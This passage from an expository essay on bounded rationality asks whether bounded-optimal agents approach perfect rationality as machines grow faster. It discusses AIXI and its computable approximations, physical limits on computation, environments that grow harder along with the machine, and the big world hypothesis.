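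This is the best evidence that a high score constrains what goes on inside an agent, but it is far from showing that the agent reasons by maximizing expected utility. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the information for planning. An enormous table with a response to every goal would contain the same information. The theorem also concerns knowledge of the environment, not utilities, since someone else supplies the goals. And it requires competence at many goals, whereas a task environment has a single utility function. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even optimal behaviour need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Russell and Subramanian's episodic environments, where one action ends each episode, are close to this case.

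Nayebi shows more precisely what an agent must keep track of. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event is 60% likely after the first and 40% likely after the second. An agent whose memory does not distinguish between them has to bet the same way after both, so its chance of winning averages 50%, one sixth below the best possible 60%. If such bets are common, an agent with a near-perfect score must therefore distinguish the two histories, but it may ignore any distinction that its tasks never test.

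Nayebi also gives conditions under which two agents' memory states come to match, apart from labelling. Both agents must have regret that approaches zero on the same family of tests, the tests must cover every relevant distinction, and neither agent's memory may contain a distinction that the tests don't require. A boundedly optimal program need not meet the last condition, because it can store useless distinctions in spare memory without scoring worse. Even when that condition is met, the theorem covers only what the agents remember, not how they calculate.

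### Must the best program choose the best action?

A program that does contain utilities might still not use them to choose the best action at every step. In standard decision theory, the best policy does so. The *Bellman equation* expresses this by defining the value of a situation $s$ as the value of the best action in it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

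Here $R(s, a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and the sum is the expected value of the situation that follows.

Christopher King (2025) argues in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* using the example of a hash function, which scrambles a string of digits in a way that is very hard to reverse. The agent sees a scrambled string and has to guess how many times the digit "e" occurs in the original. A program could get any one string right by storing its answer, but no program could store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings. The best program therefore gives the same default guess every time, although a better guess exists in almost every case. King concludes that only a whole policy, not a single action, can be called boundedly rational.

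The example needs two corrections, neither of which affects the argument. King gives the default guess as 32, but the original has 128 digits, each with 16 possible values, so the guess should be 8. A commenter noted that several originals can produce the same scrambled string, so the example needs a function that gives each original a different string.

The standard reply is to treat thinking as an action and the agent's progress in thinking as part of its situation. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, does this for agents such as a Mars rover that has to plan while a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the rover can follow its current plan or run its planning program for one more instruction. Lin proves that, under mild conditions, the combined problem of thinking and acting is again a standard decision problem. The Bellman equation therefore holds, and some policy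 chooses optimally between thinking and acting in every situation.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) uses the same idea and subtracts a fixed penalty for each computation. Suppose that one option is worth 0.5 and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and that a computation with a penalty of 0.1 would reveal which. Choosing at once is worth 0.5. Computing first is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65, so the agent should compute. With a penalty of 0.3, computing would be worth only 0.45, so the agent should choose at once. In King's example, reversing the hash function would take far too much computation. Given what the agent has computed so far, 8 is the best guess, and the best policy no longer conflicts with the best action.

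Under this reply, the equation again describes the best policy, but the program need not solve it. Lin calls optimal reasoning of this kind "utterly impractical", partly because setting up the larger problem may require running the planner to the end, when there is nothing left to decide.

The reply also assumes a fixed planner, whereas bounded optimality includes the choice of program. Suppose a mail sorter has memory for only one rule, and 70% of letters have typed addresses and 30% have handwritten ones. One rule reads only typed addresses and another reads only handwritten ones, each without error. The best program stores the rule for typed addresses and scores 0.7. The other rule would do better on a handwritten letter, but no amount of computation will help the sorter, because that rule isn't in its memory. King's objection therefore still holds when memory is too small for all the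 useful rules. With room for both rules, the sorter could read every letter, and the best program would again choose the best action each time.

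## Ideals that no machine can reach

The mail sorter with room for one rule falls short of the ideal only until it gets more memory. The argument for convergence assumes that more powerful machines can reduce every shortfall in this way. Its fifth premise is that, for any margin, some machine in the series can run a program that scores within that margin of the perfectly rational agent. This premise is easy to satisfy for chess, but harder to judge when no computer can calculate the ideal behaviour, as with AIXI, the best-known ideal agent in the theory of AI.

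### Where a finite machine is enough

In a game with known rules, known opponents and a time limit per move, some finite machine plays perfectly, and a faster one cannot play better. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) remarks that unlimited computation makes optimal chess trivial but not driving a car, because even stating the driving problem exactly is a challenge. The chess machine can also do some of its work before the game. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes building an endgame table, which lists the results of positions with few pieces left, from consulting one, and only the consulting has to fit into the time for a move.

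Some tasks without an end are almost as easy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent that knows its environment, can compute the environment's probabilities and discounts future rewards. It proves that for any margin $\varepsilon$, a program can compute a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every possible history. The program ignores the distant future. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, rewards more than 528 steps away carry less than 0.5% of the total weight, so an agent that accepts a margin of 1% can leave them out and search the rest.

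Without discounting, the premise can fail even for a simple task. Suppose an environment shows the agent a random digit every minute, then asks for one of the digits shown so far, picked at random. The score is the long-run fraction of right answers. The perfectly rational agent function specifies the right answer for every history, so it scores 1. A machine with room for a million digits can answer correctly for about two years, but eventually nearly every question is about a digit it hasn't stored, so it has to guess, and its long-run score is 0.1. A machine with a thousand times the memory also scores 0.1, so the shortfall is 0.9 for every machine in the series.

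The example works because every real machine has finite memory. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) notes that such a machine is a finite automaton, which is strictly weaker than a general-purpose computer however long it runs. With discounting, the shortfall approaches zero as machines get bigger, because the questions that overflow the memory come later and count for less.

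### An agent for every computable world

The ideal agents above know what kind of world they are in. Hutter's AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates its world. It considers every such program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simple worlds count for more. After each percept it drops the programs that predicted something else. It then follows the policy $p$ with the highest value

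$$V = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}$$

where $q$ runs over the programs that still fit the history, and $V^{pq}$ is the future reward that $p$ collects if $q$ is the true environment.

Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's observations. A 10-bit program predicts that the left lever will keep paying, and a 13-bit program predicts that only the right lever will pay from now on. The shorter program has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9 and pulls the left lever.

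AIXI is thus the perfectly rational agent for one particular distribution over environments. Other agents can earn more reward in a given environment, but none earns a higher average reward under this distribution. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence, which real systems can approach only from below. Sunehag points out that AIXI's definition ignores the agent's own computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that no program can generate a world containing a second AIXI, so the definition leaves out such worlds too.

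No program can be AIXI. If one were, a second program could simulate it and generate a world that rewards only departures from its choices. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its choices there. But AIXI gives this world some weight, so a departure would have a positive expected reward. AIXI would therefore be choosing the worse action, which contradicts its definition. Computable agents fail for a similar reason in Lattimore and Hutter's work.

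### An answer that eventually settles

A program can sometimes approach a quantity that no program can compute. A function is *limit computable* if some program can revise its answer as it runs and eventually settle on the right one. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A second program can run the first, answer "never stops" while the first is running, and change its answer to "stops" if the first one does. The answer is eventually right, but someone who reads "never stops" can't tell whether it is final.

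Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI as originally defined is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of the reference computer that fixes the program lengths. One cause is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either action will then do, but improving the estimates of their values never settles whether the values are equal or differ by a tiny amount.

The other cause is that some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended. The original definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever without further rewards, the original AIXI chooses the second action.

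Leike and Hutter remove both causes by counting all expected rewards, including those received before an ending, and accepting any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For every $\varepsilon$ above zero and every reference computer, some such policy is limit computable.

This theorem also implies a bound on the score, though Leike and Hutter do not spell out the argument. With a discount of 1% per step, rewards after step 459 make up less than 1% of the total. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, only finitely many histories can occur before then. The program settles on its answer for each history after a finite amount of computation, so some finite amount is enough for all of them. A machine that can do that much computation in every step follows the near-optimal policy for 459 steps, and its score is within $\varepsilon + 0.01$ of AIXI's. A smaller margin requires a faster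 machine, but the speed required is still finite.

So with discounting, the fifth premise holds even for AIXI's task environment, if the machines gain speed and memory without limit. It would hold without the theorem too, since the ideal behaviour over 459 steps is a finite table, which a big enough machine can store. The theorem adds that for each $\varepsilon$ there is a single program that finds the right entries when it has enough time.

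Neither argument shows how much time is enough, and for some reference computers no program can work it out. Leike and Hutter construct a world in which a signal first specifies a computer program. One action gives a reward of ½ at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if that program eventually stops, and otherwise the world ends at some point. They choose a reference computer that gives this world a weight of ½ and the usual mixture of worlds a weight of ⅛. The two actions then always differ in value by at least ⅛. An agent that stays within 1/9 of the optimal value after every history must therefore pick the better action every time, so its choices solve the halting problem. A program can do this in the limit, but no one can calculate in advance when its answers become final, because that would make the halting problem computable.

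### Running every short program

Hutter also constructs a computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, which limits programs to $l$ bits in length and $t$ steps of computation per action.

1. Before the agent starts, it checks all strings of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program never overrates itself.
2. It discards the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Each time it has to act, it runs every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward. A program that is late gets an estimate of 0.
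4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The proofs are necessary because a program could otherwise win every vote by printing a huge number. No program can compute the true expected reward, so the agent cannot check estimates against it and instead admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate it. Suppose that program A estimates 0.4 when its policy is worth 0.6, B estimates 0.5 and is worth 0.5, and C estimates 0.9 and is worth 0.1. The proof requirement excludes C, which would otherwise win, so B wins even though A's policy is better.

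Hutter's optimality theorem therefore guarantees only that AIXI*tl* always has an estimate at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. A program that acts well but cannot justify its actions with high estimates may still do better. Another weakness Hutter names is that the winning program can change from one action to the next. This can disrupt a strategy, just as a chess player who takes over in the middle of a game often struggles to continue someone else's plan.

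Each action takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, programs can be about as long as a dozen characters of text, and there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible programs. If $t$ is a billion operations, one action takes $1.3 \times 10^{39}$ operations. Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate in *Natural Intelligence* that all the world's computers together perform $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations per second. Even at the higher figure, one action would take them 4 billion years.

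For a fixed $l$, the factor $2^l$ is a constant, like the speedup in the definition of asymptotic bounded optimality, but it is so large that the guarantee is useless. More computing power doesn't help much, because ten times the computation lets the agent consider programs only 3.3 bits longer. Genewein and colleagues likewise observe that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains.

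Hutter says only that he expects the behaviour of AIXI*tl* to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ all grow, because some programs with proofs have estimates that come arbitrarily close to the best possible value. An admissible estimate never exceeds the true value of its program's policy, which never exceeds the best possible value. So as the winning estimate approaches the best value, the value of the winning policy must too. This argument covers one action at a time and gives no rate of convergence.

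The best attainable value may rise faster than AIXI*tl*'s slow progress suggests. AIXI*tl* repeats its search through all the short programs every time it acts, while a bounded-optimal program leaves the search to whoever supplies it. This can save a lot of computation. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which every cell is repeatedly replaced by the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Computing one cell after 1,024 rounds by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. Because most of the terms cancel, a short program can get the same answer by adding just two of the original cells. Someone has to discover that program, but the machine that runs it doesn't have to do the computation needed to find it.

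### Acting at once

A perfectly rational agent function gives the best action the moment it is due, but every machine takes time to compute that action. Russell and Subramanian's model divides time into steps, so a machine that finishes within one step is never late. If time is continuous, every machine is at least slightly late.

Usually this does no harm in the limit. If a decision takes $w$ operations, the machine performs $s$ operations per second, and each second of delay lowers utility by at most $c$, then the total loss from delay is at most $cw/s$, which approaches zero as $s$ grows. In the taxi example, a machine 100 times faster cuts the loss from waiting for $r_3$ from 0.35 to 0.0035. Better decisions may need more operations, but a machine 10,000 times faster can do 100 times as much computing in a hundredth of the time.

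A sudden drop in utility doesn't prevent convergence either, provided it comes after some delay. If an answer becomes worthless after a millisecond, a machine that needs half a millisecond loses no utility. Convergence fails only if the drop comes at a delay of exactly zero.

Suppose a boiler's only warning light comes on at the instant when the valve must open to prevent an explosion. Opening the valve at that instant scores 1, opening it early, which wastes steam, scores 0.6, and an explosion scores 0. A perfectly rational agent, which decides instantly, waits for the light and scores 1. Any machine that waits for the light responds too late, however fast it is, so the best program always opens the valve early. It scores 0.6 at every speed, which is 0.4 short of perfect rationality. A real boiler would tolerate some delay, however short, so a fast enough machine would score 1.

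The damage from a delay can also grow over time. Suppose a late launch puts a probe slightly off course, the error doubles every day, and nobody can correct it. Halving the delay then keeps the probe within any given distance of its course for only one more day. That is enough for convergence if the mission has a fixed length or later days count for less. On an endless mission where all days count equally, every machine eventually leaves the probe far off course.

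### Where the series of machines ends

Physics rules out a delay of zero. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics: a system with average energy $E$ needs at least

$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

to move from one distinguishable state to another, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. If a computer with a mass of one kilogram could use all its mass as energy for computing, it would perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each of them then runs more slowly.

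Some of the programs discussed so far need even more speed than this. The exhaustive chess program was $10^{50}$ times too slow, and the one-kilogram computer could provide that speedup only if the original machine ran at no more than five operations per second. AIXI*tl* with a limit of 100 bits does better, since each action would take about 2 trillionths of a second. But first the agent has to check its proofs, which takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps for proofs of up to $l_P$ bits. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Even if 200 bits were enough for the proofs, checking them would take nearly 4 million years.

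In a later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits since the Big Bang. Trying every 400-bit program (about 50 characters of text) would exceed that number of operations, even at one operation per program. The finite table that comes close to AIXI's score would also have too many rows to store in $10^{90}$ bits. It needs a row for each history, and with only two possible percepts per step, 459 steps give about $10^{138}$ histories. The table proves that some machine in an endless series comes close to the ideal, but that machine could not exist in this universe. A shorter program might do nearly as well, depending on how much structure the environment has.

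General relativity seems to offer a way round these limits. A computer that took half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in one second. It could solve the halting problem by running the program and seeing whether it halted. Some curved spacetimes appear to allow the equivalent, with a computer running for ever by its own clock while an observer waits only a finite time for its signal.

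Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects defeat such schemes. In flat space, an observer can gain computing time by accelerating away from the computer and back, like the travelling twin who ages less, but acceleration exposes the observer to heat radiation. Let $\tau$ be the time that passes for the observer and $\alpha$ the factor by which the computer's time exceeds it. For an observer who can survive temperatures up to $T$, in units where the constants of nature equal 1,

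$$\ln \alpha \le \pi T \tau$$

This bound is loose, since at room temperature it allows $\alpha$ to grow by a factor of $e$ about $10^{14}$ times per second. But $\alpha$ stays finite, so the observer never gets the infinite running time needed to solve the halting problem. Borsten and Kim find similar bounds in several curved spacetimes, though they exclude observers who consist purely of information and could travel as light.

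Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits that would bind even a superintelligence. Experiments on economies or living things take time, building things takes energy, and measurements have finite precision. Like missing information, these limits lower the ideal score as well as the machine's, so they don't widen the shortfall. Only limits on computation itself, such as the minimum time per operation and the halting problem, separate the machine from the ideal.

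In practice, "as computing power grows" describes a trend in technology. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and expects it to break down at some point. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that a current processor performs $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ operations per second, which leaves at most about 132 doublings for a one-kilogram machine. At one doubling every two years, they would run out in less than three centuries, and the last machine's shortfall would be permanent.

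## What must stay fixed in the environment

The argument for convergence compares all the machines in the series on the same task environment, so it leaves out the possibility that the tasks change as the machines get faster. People change the tasks they give hardware long before it reaches its physical limits. A post office that buys a faster sorting machine will probably give it more mail, and perhaps the handwritten letters that clerks used to read. The new machine may then make as many mistakes per letter as the old one did.

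### What "fixed" covers

A *fixed environment* is a task environment whose situations, difficulty, pace, scoring and other agents do not change when the agent's machine improves. What the agent can perceive and do must also stay the same. Opponents who buy faster computers break this condition, but the environment can change even if the agent has no opponents.

| What has to stay fixed | Its place in the formal model | How a better machine can change it |
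|---|---|---|
| The distribution of situations | The probability $p(E)$ of each environment | A hospital moves a program from routine cases to unusual ones |
| Difficulty | The complexity $n(E)$ of the environments | A post office adds handwritten letters |
| Pace | The rule that gives the next state of the world | A factory speeds up its conveyor belt |
| Scoring | The utility function $U$ | Customers who used to wait a day now want an answer in a minute |
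| The agent's reach | The sets of possible percepts and actions | Engineers add cameras, or let a program send payments as well as check them |

A fixed environment can still change over time. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses which of two biased coins to toss. Before each toss, a new coin with an unknown bias replaces one of the old ones with a certain probability. The coins keep changing, but the probability of replacement is the same whatever machine the agent runs on, so the environment is fixed.

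What triggers a change also matters. Suppose a manager looks up the speed of each sorting machine and gives the faster ones harder mail. A faster machine then faces a different task environment, and its best attainable value may be lower than a slower one's. Now suppose the manager looks only at results, making the next letter a step harder after each correct sort and a step easier after each mistake, unless it is already at the easiest level. This rule is the same for every machine, so it belongs to the environment. The second premise of the argument, that the best attainable value never falls, still holds, because a fast machine could imitate a slow one and receive the same mail.

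But the fifth premise, that some machine comes as close to the ideal as one likes, can fail under the second manager. Suppose there is no hardest level, and the score is the long-run fraction of letters sorted correctly. Every machine gets nearly all letters wrong once they are hard enough, so it keeps moving up and down the scale. In the long run it takes as many steps down as up, so at most half of its answers are right. A perfectly rational agent can read any letter, so it climbs forever and scores 1. The shortfall is therefore at least 0.5 on every machine, and a faster machine only starts failing at a harder level. If the score counted only the first thousand letters, a fast enough machine would get almost all of them right, and the shortfall would again approach zero.

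### A mail reader on faster machines

A made-up example, which borrows the accuracy curve of Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, shows how much each kind of change matters. Suppose the best program for a mail-reading machine works on each letter until the next one arrives. On a machine $k$ times faster than the original, its reading after $t$ seconds is correct with probability

$$1 - e^{-\lambda k t}$$

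where a larger $\lambda$ means easier mail. The gaps between letters follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so short gaps are common and very long ones are rare. A correct reading scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Every address is legible, so a perfectly rational agent scores 1 on every letter.

After $t$ seconds, the machine still has a probability of $e^{-\lambda k t}$ of being wrong. Averaging this over all possible gaps gives the expected shortfall per letter:

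$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\mu} e^{-t/\mu}\, e^{-\lambda k t}\, dt = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda k \mu}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ per second and an average gap of 9 seconds, the original machine has a shortfall of 0.110. The shortfall drops to 0.0122 on a machine 10 times faster and to 0.00123 on a machine 100 times faster. As long as the mail stays the same, the shortfall approaches zero as the machine gets faster.

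If the post office speeds up the mail by the same factor as the machine, the average gap becomes $\mu/k$, the two factors of $k$ cancel, and the shortfall stays at 0.110 however fast the machine gets. The original machine misread 44 of the 400 letters it received each hour, and a machine 10 times faster misreads 440 of 4,000. The post office now sorts 3,560 letters an hour correctly instead of 356, but the machine is no closer to perfection on each letter.

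The mail can also become harder. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.9/k^a$, where $a$ measures how quickly the difficulty grows. If $a$ is 0.5, for instance, a machine 100 times faster gets letters that take 10 times as much computation to read equally well. The shortfall is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 8.1\,k^{1-a}}$$

| Speedup $k$ | $a = 0$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
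| 10 | 0.0122 | 0.0376 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| 100 | 0.00123 | 0.0122 | 0.110 | 0.552 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000123 | 0.00123 | 0.110 | 0.925 |

The shortfall approaches zero if $a$ is below 1, stays constant if $a$ equals 1, and rises towards 1 if $a$ is greater than 1. The environment can therefore change without preventing convergence, as long as the demands on the machine grow more slowly than its computing power.

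A machine can improve greatly while its shortfall stays constant. When $a$ equals 1, the error rate stays the same over the years. The machine with a speedup of 100 misreads 11% of its letters, but the original machine would misread 92.5% of those same letters.

When $a$ is greater than 1, the best attainable value falls from each machine to the next. By the second premise, this cannot happen in a fixed environment. The fifth premise still holds for each kind of mail separately, because a fast enough machine can read any given kind almost perfectly. But by the time that machine exists, the post office is handling harder letters.

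Several changes can block convergence together even if none of them would do so alone. Let the mail arrive $k^b$ times faster, and let a misread letter cost $k^c$ instead of 1, perhaps because customers trust the better machine with more valuable post. Costs on different machines are only comparable in a common unit, such as euros. The expected shortfall becomes

$$\frac{k^c}{1 + 8.1\,k^{1-a-b}}$$

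If none of the three exponents is negative, this approaches zero only when $a + b + c$ is less than 1. If each exponent is 0.4 and the speedup is 100, any one of the changes alone would leave a shortfall of about 0.008, but all three together would leave one of about 0.30, nearly three times the original machine's. Someone who checks difficulty, pace and stakes one at a time could therefore find that the shortfall shrinks in each case and wrongly predict that it will shrink when all three change together.

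Changing what the agent can perceive or do has a different effect, because it also changes the ideal score. Suppose that 5% of addresses are too smudged for the machine's camera, so even a perfectly rational agent could score only 0.95. The original machine scores 0.846, a shortfall of 0.104. A sharper camera makes the smudged addresses legible, but each takes 10 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The ideal score rises to 1 and the machine's score to 0.868, so the machine sorts more letters correctly but its shortfall from perfect rationality grows to 0.132.

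More ways to act can have the same effect. An agent with 10 on/off switches has 1,024 combinations, and one with 20 has over a million. A program that checked every combination would need a machine about a thousand times faster to choose as quickly after its switches doubled from 10 to 20. A better program might not have to check them all, but the perfectly rational agent benefits from the new switches immediately, without needing a faster machine.

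### Memory and the number of possibilities

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) proves a similar result about memory instead of speed. An agent repeatedly guesses which of $N$ possibilities is true. After each guess it receives a noisy signal, but it never finds out whether the guess was right. Its memory has only $M$ states, so it cannot keep a full record of the signals. Its score is the long-run fraction of correct guesses. With unlimited memory, a perfectly rational agent would eventually identify the truth and score 1. An agent with a small memory never settles on an answer, because a run of misleading signals can always change its guess.

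Leung works through small cases in which all possibilities are equally likely. Suppose a signal for the true possibility is twice as likely as a signal for any particular false one. With two possibilities and two memory states, the agent does best by believing the latest signal, and it is wrong a third of the time. A third memory state lets it be undecided. The agent rarely reacts to a contrary signal, and when it does, it needs a second one before it changes sides. This can bring its error rate arbitrarily close to a fifth.

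If a third possibility is added as well, an agent that assigns one memory state to each possibility is wrong half the time. It does better by ignoring one possibility and using all three memory states to tell the other two apart. It is then always wrong when the ignored possibility is true, but its overall error rate is about 47%. So when the number of possibilities and the number of memory states both rise from two to three, the error rate increases from 33% to about 47%, at least with the better of the two designs that Leung compares.

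Leung proves that if the number of possibilities, $N$, is fixed, the loss approaches zero as the number of memory states, $M$, grows. An upper bound on the loss shrinks by a constant factor with every $N$ memory states added, so it falls more slowly in worlds with more possibilities. Leung then lets $N$ grow in proportion to $M^h$. If $h$ is less than 1, the loss still approaches zero, as long as the signals continue to distinguish the possibilities. If $h$ is 1 or more, the loss generally does not approach zero. When no small group of possibilities is much more likely than the rest, the loss rises to 1 and the agent learns almost nothing. If one possibility has a prior probability of ½ and the others share the remainder equally, the loss approaches ½, because the agent can do little better than always guessing the likely one.

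For Leung's agent, as for the mail reader, the threshold is the point where demands grow as fast as resources. At that point the mail reader's shortfall stays at 0.110, but Leung's agent can lose everything. It has a constant number of memory states per possibility, so it can store only a limited amount of evidence for each one, while the number of wrong answers it might drift into keeps growing. Knowing that the machine and the world grow at the same rate is therefore not enough to predict the shortfall.

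### The big world hypothesis

Researchers disagree about whether machines or their problems usually grow faster. In a 2024 paper, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who study reinforcement learning (how agents learn from rewards), defend the *big world hypothesis*. According to a notice of an earlier talk by Javed from Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the best policy. Such an agent must use approximations. Javed and Sutton maintain that the hypothesis will still hold as computing power grows. The opposing view is that many problems have solutions simple enough for an agent to represent with capacity to spare.

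Each view fits some problems. Any modern computer could store a complete table for noughts and crosses. But the price of electricity depends on the weather, the state of power stations and the plans of millions of customers, and no computer stores all of that. It is unclear how many problems fit each view, partly because people choose which problems to work on. They may give up on a task that is too big for their computers, or move to a bigger one when they have capacity to spare.

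The hypothesis doesn't by itself refute the argument for convergence, because an agent that cannot represent the best policy may still score almost as well. The mail reader is never certain of an address at any finite speed, but if the mail stays the same, its shortfall approaches zero as it gets faster. The world blocks convergence only if the part of it that affects the score grows along with the agent, so being larger than the agent is not enough.

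Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026), who organized the workshop *RL in Big Worlds*, add that an agent in a big world observes only a small part of the world's state. Like other missing information, this lowers both the ideal score and the machine's, so it need not widen the gap between them.

The performance of large language models suggests that the world has so far been bigger than the agents, and also that agents approach the ideal on a fixed task. Kumar and colleagues point out that these models have improved steadily over the whole range of computing budgets that developers could afford. The larger models could not have kept improving in this way if the smaller ones had had capacity to spare. When a larger model predicts the same text better than a smaller one, it also comes closer to the ideal on that text.

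### Learning with limited computation

Kumar and colleagues study agents that learn throughout their lives in a big world. These agents try to maximize their average reward over an endless future, with a limit on how much they can compute at each step. An agent's history of observations grows without end, so no machine can go through all of it before every action. The agent has to carry a summary, which Kumar and colleagues call the *agent state*, and update it as new observations come in.

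They prove how much the size of this summary limits performance when the task is to predict what comes next. The agent gives probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $U$ the agent state. Let $D_0$ be the average error of a prediction based on no data, and $D_U$ the average error of the best prediction based on $U$, both compared with the best prediction from the complete history. Then

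$$D_0 - D_U = I(Y; U) \le H(U)$$

where $I(Y;U)$ is the amount of information that the agent state contains about the outcome and $H(U)$ is the amount of information it contains altogether.

Suppose an agent sees a random string of ten 0s and 1s and later has to predict that the same string will come up again. Without any data, its error is 10 bits, since there are 1,024 equally likely strings. If its state can hold only 4 bits, it can reduce the error to 6 bits at best, which is like guessing among 64 strings. With room for 10 bits, it can reduce the error to zero. So when the useful part of the past has a fixed size, enough memory can remove this error, as long as the agent stores the right things. A larger neural network does not guarantee that it will. Kumar and colleagues note that large networks typically use only a fraction of their storage for information from the data.

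Without enough capacity, the agent must either forget something useful or fail to take in something new. Kumar and colleagues prove that the error from missing information is exactly the sum of these two losses. Only information with a future use counts, so an agent loses nothing by forgetting what will never matter again. It also loses little by forgetting something it can quickly relearn, like a software engineer who brushes up on a programming language at the start of a year-long project.

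Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited computation typically has *regret* that never goes away. Regret measures how far the agent's average reward falls below that of a benchmark agent that knows some hidden fact, such as the biases of the coins. This is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks, because the perfectly rational agent doesn't know the hidden fact either. Kumar and colleagues warn against using a benchmark agent that knows every future observation. If the observations are tosses of a fair coin, that benchmark agent predicts every toss correctly, and no agent without its knowledge can match it. An agent that always gives heads a probability of ½ then has permanent regret, even though its shortfall from perfect rationality is zero.

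The electricity example describes a real shortfall. Suppose prices follow one pattern in summer and another in winter, and neither pattern ever changes. An agent with enough memory learns both and has nothing more to learn. A smaller agent has room for only one, so the best it can do is relearn the current pattern every season. At the start of each season, it will always make mistakes that the larger agent avoids, even though the environment is completely regular.

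Russell and Subramanian likewise remark that a learning agent too small for its world has no stable best configuration. Such an agent can still have a bounded-optimal program. The program that relearns the pattern every season stays the same while the contents of its memory change, and it may be the best program for its machine.

Doubling the smaller agent's memory solves its problem in a fixed environment. Faster processing alone might not help, because the agent sees only one new price a day and may need several weeks of prices to recognize the pattern. If larger agents had to predict prices in more countries, each with its own patterns, the problem could recur at every size. So an agent of a given size can keep learning forever even if a series of larger and larger agents converges.

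### Agents inside their world

An agent might be too small for its world, whatever problems people choose for it, because it is part of that world. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of that environment. An agent inside the environment can't straightforwardly do so, because a complete model would have to include the agent itself in full detail.

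In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea. They consider worlds that can carry out any computation and in which every part follows the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern that occupies a finite number of cells, so it has a finite number of internal states. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that there are always behaviours such an agent cannot produce. A bigger agent can produce more of them, but the grid is infinite, so the agent is always smaller than its world.

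They then propose a goal for which this limit always matters. An agent's *interactivity* is

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where "future" and "past" stand for records of what the agent perceives and does. The first term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future record, and the second is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past record. If the two lengths are 1,000 and 200 bits, the interactivity is 800 bits. An agent that repeats one action for ever has a low score because its future is simple from the start. An agent that acts at random also has a low score, because its past is no help in predicting its future. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but still follows from experience.

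Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows roughly in proportion to its capacity. If the agent's future is long enough, a bigger agent can always score higher, so ever larger agents would keep improving without approaching any ideal. The argument for convergence does not apply to a goal like this, because the argument's fourth premise requires the perfectly rational score to be finite.

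Lewandowski and colleagues' best-known claim is that an agent seeking interactivity is suboptimal if it stops learning. For this result they replace program length, which no computer can calculate in general, with prediction error. The agent predicts its own future observations and actions, and its score is the error of a frozen copy of its predictor minus the error of the predictor that keeps learning. If the agent stops updating its predictor, the two errors are equal and the score drops to zero at once. If instead it stops changing how it chooses actions, its behaviour becomes regular enough for the predictor to learn fully, and further learning no longer reduces the error. They note that their setting meets two conditions that *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) set for test environments: finite capacity limits every agent, and every agent that stops learning does worse than it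 could.

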